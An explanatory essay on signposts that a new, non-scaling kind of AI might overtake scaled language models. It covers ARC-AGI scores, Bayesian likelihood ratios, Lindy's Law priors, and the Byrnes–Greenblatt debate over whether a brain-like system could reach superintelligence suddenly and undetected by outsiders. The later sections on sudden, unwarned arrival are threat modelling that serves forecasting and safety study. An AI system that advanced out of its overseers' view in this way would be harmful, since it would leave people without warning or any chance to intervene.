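# Signs that a new kind of AI is overtaking scaled language models, and how each can mislead

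## Language-model scaling and the approaches that might replace it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are LLMs. Their makers have improved them largely by scaling, which means adding training compute (the calculations used to train a model), data, and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Some researchers expect a different kind of system to surpass LLMs. Such a system would belong to a non-scaling paradigm if its gains came from a different learning algorithm and not mainly from more compute or data. One candidate is an AI that learns and plans the way the human brain does.

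A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that is more likely if a new kind of AI is overtaking scaled language models than if it is not. Four candidates are small systems that match frontier models on novel puzzles, artificial agents that learn as fast as people, quick results from brain-inspired ventures, and falling returns to pretraining, the first and broadest stage of LLM training. Whether these four qualify depends on what LLMs already do and on what rival approaches need.

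### How developers build a frontier LLM

Pretraining uses a very large body of text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that does come next would have received a higher probability. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token, averaged over the text. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of two bits, and a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, so a loss of two bits gives a perplexity of four, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

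The loss in bits is also the space per token that a computer would need to store the text with the model's help. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), therefore treats a predictor and a compressor as the same thing, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways to harness the intelligence that this one process yields. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), adds that the loss describes only the raw pretrained model. It helps researchers forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not depend on the next stage, when the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

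That next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error: the model produces an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. At first the rewards came mostly from people who rated answers. Labs now rely increasingly on tasks that a program can mark, such as code and mathematical proofs, and this accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. (The publication shares its name with the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs.) *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic. The model writes several answers to one problem, a checker gives each a reward r, and each answer then gets an "advantage":

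A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds now and then, and pretraining is what supplies one.

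A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but its test-time compute, the computation it uses while working on a problem, can vary. Much of this compute goes into a chain of thought, written reasoning in which the model tries ideas and corrects itself before it answers. ARC-AGI is a series of tests built from novel visual puzzles and games that people can solve without special training. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000. Using more compute improves results, but it is expensive. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in late 2024 solved 76% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle.

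### The rival families

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that would use the learning and planning principles of the human brain. The idea is appealing because people learn from very little data and use very little power. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts that brain-like AGI could arrive suddenly and run on modest hardware. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, was more cautious about the human advantage in an interview with Transformer. He said people may only be better at learning things that matter in a human world, which would not help much with predicting how a protein folds.

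A world model predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts in it, so the agent can test actions in simulation before taking them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants such models to predict a compressed summary of the scene instead of every pixel. The evidence on whether LLMs have world models is mixed. A small GPT trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, but transformers that predicted New York driving directions almost flawlessly had internal maps full of impossible routes.

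One possible replacement is reinforcement learning without any pretraining on human text. The precedent is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which beat the chess engine Stockfish in 2017 without having seen a human game. The same learning method could work for other games, although AlphaZero's knowledge of chess would not carry over to them. David Silver, who led that work, is betting that the same approach will reach superintelligence.

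Small recursive networks make many passes over a problem using very few parameters. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in a large LLM. It starts with a guess at a puzzle's solution and improves it in up to 16 steps.

Symbolic systems manipulate explicit rules or programs that a person can read. In the 1970s programmers wrote the rules by hand, for instance by asking doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, so the systems lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words. Newer systems search for their own rules. Case and Danger describe one such system, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It uses no neural network and looks for the short program that best reproduces a puzzle's examples. Mixed, or neurosymbolic, systems combine this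 kind of search, or a set of symbolic concepts, with an LLM or another neural network.

### A rival may still depend on scale

Several of these families still need scale, even though they are not LLMs. Waymo's driverless cars run on a non-LLM system that learns from experience. It has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, whereas Florida law requires 50 supervised hours of a learner driver. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly "GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as LLMs did after GPT-2, they would need far more data, of a kind that is scarcer than text. To collect it, start-ups now pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. If world models overtook LLMs, the leading firms might well be those that already own the most compute.

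The opposite mistake is to take small hardware as proof that a system is not an LLM. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 ARC contests, which limit hardware and running time. The entry reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors, but it ran an LLM with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder had pruned and compressed to fit. Someone had to train that model at scale first, and the contest's limits do not apply to that training.

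Tiny networks, symbolic solvers and brain-like AGI are the candidates that seem to avoid scale. Results from the tiny networks and symbolic solvers have so far come mainly from narrow tasks, and nobody has built brain-like AGI.

### Near and far branches

The phrase "new paradigm" is just as vague. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander arranges the history of AI as an evolutionary tree. The trunk begins with neural networks in the 1950s and passes through the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer and the LLM (2017), chatbots shaped by human feedback (2022) and test-time reasoning (2024). A successor to LLMs must share some ancestor with them, and the useful question is how far back that ancestor is. Alexander thinks that general AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably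 use deep learning. LeCun's alternative branches off after deep learning but before the LLM. The critic Gary Marcus expects a hybrid of deep learning and something else. AlexNot, which has no neural network, would not be on the tree.

Test-time reasoning shows how closely a new approach can be related to scaled language models. According to Chollet and colleagues, developers scaled up base LLMs more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best ARC-AGI scores stayed around 34%. Scores jumped when systems began to adapt to each puzzle at test time. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that scaled pretraining would fail on these puzzles and that a new idea was needed would have been right. That idea arrived within about a year, as an addition to LLMs, from a company that already made them.

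Alexander also uses the tree to estimate waiting times. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years will, at the median, last another n. The chance of waiting more than t further years is usually given as n/(n + t), which implies a 25% chance that the wait ends within n/3 years. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. These numbers deserve little weight, because each rests on a single gap and on Alexander's choice of landmarks. Even so, they are enough to make "LLMs are not enough" a poor reason for confidence that general AI is decades away.

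He argues that frontier labs will not risk pursuing an alternative while LLMs still turn scale into results. If scaling stopped producing gains, he predicts, the labs would spend a few months trying out ideas they already had, and progress would then resume from where it had stopped. This account is plausible for a near branch that can use the labs' existing compute. It is much less plausible for a system that needs little compute, because a small outside group could build one without waiting for LLMs to stall.

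### Three senses of overtaking

People who say that a new kind of AI is "overtaking" LLMs can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the new system gets better results per unit of compute. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, for example, plots scores against the cost of each task. AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the third-placed entry in the 2025 contest. Case and Danger put its cost at $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times cheaper than that year's best entries. But a system can be more efficient at low scores and never reach high ones. Cost per task also leaves out training, so an entry that starts from a model somebody else paid to train can look more efficient than it is.

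A stronger claim is that the new system has an ability that LLMs lack, such as learning a physical skill from a few dozen hours of practice and keeping it. LLMs keep gaining abilities they used to lack, so a claim like this needs a date.

The strongest claim is that LLMs have been replaced at the frontier, meaning that the most capable general systems, which leading developers train and the public uses, are no longer LLMs. Hybrids make this harder to judge, since an LLM could be one component of its successor. Marblestone grants that LLMs might even invent that successor, but does not expect this soon.

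Small systems that match frontier models on puzzles are evidence only about efficiency on that kind of puzzle. Agents that learn as fast as people are evidence about the missing abilities, particularly sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Quick results from brain-inspired ventures could be relevant to any of the three senses. A demonstration that used few resources would be evidence about efficiency, while a product that beat frontier models at general work would show that replacement had begun. Falling returns to pretraining are relevant only to replacement, and only indirectly, because they would weaken the labs' reason for staying with LLMs without showing that anything else is better.

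### The ARC-AGI tests

Much of the evidence on small systems and fast learners comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. A puzzle in the first two versions shows typically two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the left grid into the right one. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that coloured shapes fall to the bottom. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

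ARC-AGI-1 proved vulnerable to brute force. In the 2020 contest, entries that mostly searched through huge numbers of candidate programs together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, though the best single entry solved 20%. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, but Chollet and colleagues found that their participants completed only 66% of the test grids they attempted.

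ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the controls and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores each level by comparing h, the number of actions that a good but not exceptional human player needed, with a, the number that the AI took:

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, so a high score is evidence of sample efficiency but not of low compute use.

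| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from example grids | Infer several interacting rules | Learn an unexplained game by playing |
| Typical human time | About 30 seconds | 2.7 minutes | A few minutes for most games |
| Semi-private set | 100 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 55 games |
| Private set | 100 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 55 games |

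Scores have risen very fast. Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% for $26,000, or roughly $470 a game. Some of that rise may come from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In the launch runs, the model's whole reply carried over to the next turn, whereas the September harness let the model choose which notes to keep. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports winning scores of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the contests that ended in December.

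Any such score means little unless the reader knows which set of tasks it comes from. Anyone can download the public tasks, study them and train on them. The organisers don't publish the semi-private tasks, but they use them to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies' servers have processed them and some could leak. They use the private tasks to test contest entries that run offline. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes this division for ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks include 400 for training and 400 for evaluation. The "public leaderboard" that contestants see during a contest can mislead because, despite its name, its scores for ARC-AGI-2 come from the semi-private tasks. The private tasks decide the final ranking.

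Keeping a test's questions secret does not fully protect it. When the organisers ran Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours and gave the grids as numbers, yet the model still labelled 3 green and 6 magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in what the model learned, although they cannot say how much this raises its score. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation therefore made the hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a score on those games proves nothing. The ARC-AGI-2 sets are closer in difficulty, with human accuracy within one percentage point across them. Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score on public puzzles with other entries' scores on private ones. Those two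 sets are at least about equally hard for people, but a developer can still tune a solver to the public puzzles.

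## How much one sign should change a forecast

Bayes' rule determines how much a sign should change a forecast. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, a CIA paper, proposes using Bayes' theorem for strategic warning, where analysts weigh "imminent attack" against "no imminent attack" on the evidence available at the time. Forecasters can likewise weigh "a new kind of AI is overtaking LLMs" against "no new kind of AI is overtaking LLMs".

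### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 10% probability that a changeover is under way. A small system then matches a frontier model on novel puzzles. The forecaster thinks the chance of this result is 60% if a changeover is under way and 30% if not, a likelihood ratio of 2. That doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to 2/11, or about 18%.

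The answer is still so low because most appearances of the sign would be false alarms, even though the sign is twice as likely during a changeover as at other times. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a changeover, and the sign would appear in 60 of those. It would also appear in 270 of the other 900.

Now suppose the forecaster learns that the small system contains a compressed LLM. Entries like that might appear with probability 0.2 whether or not a changeover was under way, since anyone can compress an existing model. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the forecast returns to 10%. If the system turned out to contain no LLM, the same news would deserve more weight than it first received:

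| What the forecaster learns | Probability if a changeover is under way | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small system matches the frontier | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% |
| It does, and it contains an LLM | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 10% |
| It does, and it contains no LLM | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 31% |
| No small system matches the frontier | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 6% |

The 18% was an average of the 10% and the 31%, weighted by how likely each kind of system was. As in the last row, anyone who would raise a forecast on seeing a sign has to lower it, usually by less, when the sign fails to appear.

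### Why signs do not simply multiply

If four signs each had a likelihood ratio of 2 and were independent, the forecaster could multiply the ratios to get 16. The odds would become 16 to 9, and the probability 64%. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends working with logarithms, which turn this multiplication into addition, so each doubling of the odds counts as one more unit of evidence. Independent here means that once the forecaster knows whether a changeover is under way, seeing one sign makes the others no more or less likely.

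That assumption is doubtful here, because better LLMs could produce all four signs even if no new kind of AI were overtaking them. Contest entrants, game-playing agents and start-ups could all build on the same downloadable LLM, and labs that had moved their spending to reinforcement learning might report smaller gains from pretraining.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a common cause, whether or not a changeover is under way, and that it always produces all four signs. Without it, the signs appear independently, each with probability 0.5 during a changeover and 0.125 otherwise. Each sign taken alone still has a probability of 0.6 or 0.3, exactly as before. But the probability of seeing all four is now

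- with a changeover: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴ = 0.25
- without one: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴ ≈ 0.2002

Together, the four signs have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, which raises the forecast from 10% to 12%. They are weaker evidence than a single sign would be to a forecaster who had not yet looked for the others, because the common cause would produce all four. If the forecaster could rule out the common cause, each sign would have a ratio of 4, the four together would have a ratio of 256, and the forecast would rise to 97%. Checking whether the signs share a source can therefore be far more useful than finding a fifth sign.

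Richards Heuer, who wrote a well-known book on intelligence analysis, included a similar check in his method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. One of its eight steps is to ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong, misleading or open to another interpretation.

### A starting probability from Lindy's Law

The example simply assumed a prior of 10%. Scott Alexander's use of Lindy's Law is one way to obtain such a number. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the rule can follow from a constant but unknown risk. Suppose an approach faces the same annual risk k of losing its lead every year, and that at the outset every value of k from zero to some maximum K is equally likely. For a given k, the approach lasts T years with probability e^(−kT). The average over all values of k is (1 − e^(−KT))/(KT), which is very close to 1/(KT) once KT is large.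 For an approach that has already lasted s years, then,

P(still dominant after t more years) = [1/(K(s + t))] ÷ [1/(Ks)] = s/(s + t)

In this model, each year the approach survives is evidence that k was low all along, since the approach does not become sturdier with age.

Alexander's 25% figures come from setting s/(s + t) equal to 3/4, which gives t = s/3. That is three years for another LLM-sized advance (s = 9) and about five for one the size of deep learning (s = 16). The same formula gives a 10% chance within s/9 years, or one year for an LLM-sized advance, which matches the prior in the worked example.

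Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, disputes a popular derivation of the rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott reasons that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's lifetime, so there is an even chance that at least half of that lifetime is still to come. Caves replies that this is true only when the observer doesn't know the thing's age. Once the observer knows it, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last.

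In 1999, Caves listed 24 dogs and picked out the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that the dog would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Caves still allows the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. The probability of a total lifetime T then falls off as 1/T², as it does for long lifetimes in Ord's model. The two works therefore largely agree about when the rule is reasonable, and the dispute is over whether AI research is such a case. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander himself limits the rule to "conditions of true ignorance". He treats AI research as a black box, applies the rule to the trend of AI progress since 2019, and gets a 22% chance that the seven-year-old trend ends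 within two more years.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that AI research is not a black box. The rule uses only the time since the last breakthrough and ignores the intervals between earlier ones. In 2007, forty years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of another forty years for the next breakthrough, but by Alexander's dates deep learning arrived in 2010. One reply, apparently from Alexander, was that recent intervals should count for more because the pace of the field may have changed. That is sensible, but it replaces the rule with a judgement about trends.

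The result also depends on the start date chosen for the dominance of LLMs. Starting from the chatbots of 2022 gives s = 4, and the 25% point arrives in 16 months instead of three years. The present is also not a random moment to ask, since people began to wonder about a successor to LLMs because LLMs had recently become important.

Even when forecasters agree on a starting date, they still have to choose the shape of the curve. Ord discusses versions that amount to raising s/(s + t) to a power. With a power of 2, which makes the average remaining life equal to the current age, the chance that a nine-year-old approach has ended reaches 25% after 1.4 years. With a power of ½, which follows from a model where robustness drifts up and down at random, it reaches 25% after seven years. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) extends this objection to a forecaster too ignorant to exclude any such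 curve, for whom the whole family of curves yields no prediction.

Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies in Astral Codex Ten that the number of researchers also grows, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI systems may soon speed up the search. He therefore treats Lindy's Law as a useful upper bound on the wait. But an advance as large as the LLM could be an addition to LLMs, or could need just as much compute. The rule also doesn't cover how long a new idea would take to reach the frontier, which is disputed. It therefore probably gives too high a prior probability for a changeover to a non-scaling paradigm.

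The resulting forecast depends heavily on the prior. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 5% forecast to just under 10%, and a 25% forecast to 40%. People who disagree about the prior can still agree about the ratio, so it is useful to state the two separately.

### Ways to misjudge the ratio

People often credit the wrong part of a system for its success. A successful system may combine a new learning algorithm with an LLM, a carefully built harness and a large amount of search at test time, and its developers may attribute the result to the algorithm. An ablation can check this by removing the algorithm and measuring how much the score falls. If the score barely falls, the result was about as likely whether or not a new kind of AI is overtaking scaled language models, so it should barely change the forecast.

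Another mistake is to leave out earlier compute, such as the compute used to train the LLM inside Frieder's 2026 contest entry. The omission is harder to spot when a small system learned from a larger model than when it contains one.

Selecting the best of many attempts can be just as misleading. Suppose an entry chosen before a contest has a 5% chance of reaching some high score if a changeover is under way and a 1% chance if not. Its success would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and would raise a 10% forecast of a changeover to 36%. But if 100 independent teams with the same chances enter and the public hears only about the winner, the chance that at least one reaches the score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%, with a changeover and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, without one. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the forecast rises only to 15%. The same thing happens when one team runs a hundred versions of its system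 and publishes only the best result.

A forecaster can be right about a new idea and wrong about who benefits, because LLM developers may adopt it, as they did with test-time reasoning. A new method's success is therefore evidence of a discovery, but much weaker evidence that the method is replacing LLMs. Adoption can also hide a real replacement, since a lab might keep calling its product an LLM after a different learning algorithm had begun to produce most of its gains.

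### Why the threshold has to come first

*Structured Intelligence Analysis Techniques*, by Çencen, Kocamanoğlu and Berk, describes a technique called "Indicators or Signposts of Change" as a powerful support for intelligence analysts' other structured methods. In a similar step of Heuer's method, analysts identify milestones that would indicate that events were taking an unexpected course. They also delete evidence that has no "diagnosticity", meaning that it does not help to separate the hypotheses. This is the same as removing any sign with a likelihood ratio of 1. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of Heuer's book, advises analysts who think they already know the answer to ask what would change their mind, and then to look for it.

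It matters whether a forecaster defines a sign before or after seeing the result, because a vague sign can fit almost any result. "A small system matches frontier models" might mean that it scores 40% or 90% on a test, and the comparison might be with this month's best LLM or last year's. A forecaster who chooses among these readings after seeing the score is selecting the best of many attempts, which shrinks the likelihood ratio. Fast progress makes this worse. A small system that scored 20% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been far ahead of every frontier model when the benchmark launched in March 2026, but far behind GPT-6 Astra by September.

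A usable version of the sign might require a system to come within five points of the best LLM on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games by the end of 2027, using less than a thousandth of that LLM's training compute. The system's total would include the compute used to train every model it contains or learned from. The score would have to come from the first official submission, and an ablation would have to show that the new learning algorithm accounts for most of it. To count as evidence of replacement, the system would also have to keep its lead for a year while LLM developers tried to copy the idea. Labs often keep their training compute secret, so the forecaster should decide beforehand whose estimate to use.

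A strict threshold misses more changeovers than a loose one. If the sign had a probability of 0.2 during a changeover and 0.02 otherwise, seeing it would raise a forecast of 10% to 53%, but it would not appear in four out of five changeovers. A CIA paper on discontinuous change lists several reasons why analysts miss such events, including fixed mind-sets and a reluctance to warn "for fear of crying wolf". Someone with that fear will tend to set the threshold too high. It is better to set two thresholds in advance, a loose one that prompts a closer look and a strict one that justifies a large change of forecast.

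*Bayes Theorem for Analysis* suggests estimating the probabilities by replaying past crises using only the evidence that analysts had before the outcome. For AI, a forecaster could count how often a small or unusual system beat the leading approach on some test and no changeover followed. That would give a rough figure for the probability of seeing the sign without a changeover. The probability of seeing it during a changeover is much harder to estimate, because Alexander's list contains only a handful of major advances. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a CIA paper on three forecasting projects, reports that the Bayesian method gave its least satisfying results on the Middle East, the most complex of the three problems.

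## Whether a changeover would give any warning

A forecaster who has chosen good signs and set strict thresholds could still see nothing before a changeover. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the fullest case for expecting this. Byrnes predicts that a small group with little hardware will turn an obscure line of research into superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He puts the time between the first impressive result and superintelligence at two years at most, and thinks it could be less than a week.

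### The argument from the cortex

Byrnes regards the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random, learns from experience and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain. So at least one compact and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and neuroscientists still disagree about how it works. Byrnes thinks that LLMs lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

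Different learning algorithms can get very different results from the same compute, so he sees no reason why a successor should need an LLM-sized data centre. He guesses that one gaming GPU (graphics processor) could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He also estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for 2022's LLMs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. At a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second each, ten H100s would need 23 days, which is roughly consistent with his estimate.

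For warning, Byrnes's most important claim is that once the new approach does anything impressive, perhaps 0–30 person-years of further work will lead to superintelligence. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario based on LLMs, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. Thirty person-years would occupy 15 people for two years. But an impressive result would attract hundreds of researchers, and 300 people would finish the work in about five weeks if it could be divided perfectly.

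None of this means that the changeover is close. Byrnes expects a long wait followed by a sudden change. He estimates, with little confidence, that superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

### Why usefulness might come last

LLMs became useful early because pretraining teaches them human skills by having them imitate what people write. Byrnes thinks this produces abilities quickly but can't go beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would learn differently. A person who hears an unfamiliar claim usually asks what it means instead of just repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language, so people don't need an example to copy.

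A system of this kind would have to reach human understanding unaided. Byrnes expects that to be hard, but every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would also have stopped the system from using language or doing valuable intellectual work, so researchers would have removed them all by the time the system was useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, which started from nothing. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human player takes a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that level takes very little more.

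He adds that improvements would be easy to find after that point. Developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster, or make copies that share what they learn. They could also search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for tricks they had missed. He says anyone who expects slow progress has to name an ingredient that a system with impressive results would still lack and that hundreds of person-years of experiments would fail to supply. The long series of efficiency gains that LLMs have needed is an obvious candidate. In a July 2026 addition, Byrnes responds by citing a later post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and attributes those gains to LLMs' dependence on data and compute, which he says a brain-like system would not share.

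Part of the argument is true by definition. Byrnes points out that a rival gets little attention or money until it does something that LLMs cannot. The better LLMs become, the more capable a rival must be before anyone notices it, and the less it must then improve to reach superintelligence. This would shorten the warning even if he were entirely wrong about the cortex.

### What there would be to see

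Byrnes expects the new systems to be little known, little used and far less impressive than LLMs until less than two years before superintelligence. The evidence would be toy models, research papers and shared code. He compares this stage to probabilistic programming today, which beats a few benchmarks and has some enthusiasts and a few niche commercial uses. Robotics is the one industry where he thinks an early version might already be making money. A tiny network that solves ARC puzzles could be one of these toy models.

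He also expects the developers to skip deployment. They would not need revenue to pay for a cheap system's next training run, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by turning it into a product. Some developers might hold back for safety or ethical reasons. Superintelligence could then arrive while they were still testing the system.

Successes with toy models and in niche fields are poor signs of a changeover. Dozens of unusual approaches beat a benchmark or two every year, whether or not one of them is about to overtake LLMs, so the likelihood ratio of such successes is close to 1.

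Small experiments can also hide a method's strength. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. Most of the innovations tested experimentally had small benefits that did not depend on scale, and together these came to less than a tenfold gain. A method that improves with scale could look mediocre in a small model and excel in a large one. Because a score at one size may reveal very little, it is better to compare several sizes of the same system and measure how fast it improves as it grows.

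This finding also counts against Byrnes. If the best methods show their advantage only at scale, someone has to run them at scale before they can overtake existing ones, and a large cluster is much harder to overlook than ten chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such methods as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is an unreliable guide to future progress. That is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from LLMs, including Byrnes's main critic.

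### The case for a longer warning

That critic is Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He grants that a successor to LLMs may be very different from them, but expects weaker versions to come first. He expects developers to combine these with LLMs or other techniques, so the new approach would partly merge into existing trends. He also expects each level of ability to appear first on a very large cluster. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would use far more hardware to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

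He argues that a simple core does not imply quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but researchers needed many years to develop it. He also names compute efficiency as the missing ingredient that Byrnes asked for. An early version might need 1,000 times the compute that a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. One commenter puts a lifetime's compute at roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, a thousand lifetimes would cost about $200 million. A group that spent this much would need investors and a large supply of chips, and outsiders could notice both.

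The two also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks that developers would also train an early brain-like system on human text, perhaps using 10²⁶ calculations, because this would make a weak version useful sooner. Byrnes doubts this. He thinks that someone with a module in their head that made them repeat whatever they heard would learn less. He adds that any hybrid would probably do no better than an LLM, and that his prediction only covers systems that can do what LLMs cannot. Such a hybrid would therefore not contradict his prediction, but if it equalled LLMs with a fraction of the compute, it would give forecasters strong evidence of a more efficient method before the jump.

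Greenblatt's probabilities are easy to misread because the lowest, about 3%, is for an extreme version of Byrnes's forecast. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's forecast allows up to two years. For a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, Greenblatt gives 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% before superintelligence. He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. That investment shows that progress in LLMs comes with plenty of warning, but it is weaker evidence about a rival kind of AI that can be built without investors.

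Greenblatt's "more than a year" is the time between a system on a big cluster and one on a gaming GPU. But the system on the cluster might already have overtaken LLMs, and he doesn't say how much warning would come before that.

Someone with a big cluster also has to want to try the idea. If Scott Alexander is right that frontier labs will not risk an alternative while LLMs keep improving, a promising algorithm could stay small for years. If a lab did become interested, it could scale the algorithm up very quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but according to Astral Codex Ten, developers spent most of that time building up compute, which the labs now have. A lab could move from a promising paper to a brain-sized training run without any visible construction, and only its staff would be warned.

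### How much compute it takes to pass people

Greenblatt tests the AlphaZero analogy with the training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose from 2,400 to 4,000. That took it from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. He measures the rise in standard deviations (SDs) of human skill, assuming that between 100,000 and a million people play seriously, and gets about 1.9. Since compute grows in proportion to training time,

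gain per tenfold compute = 1.9 / log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 SDs

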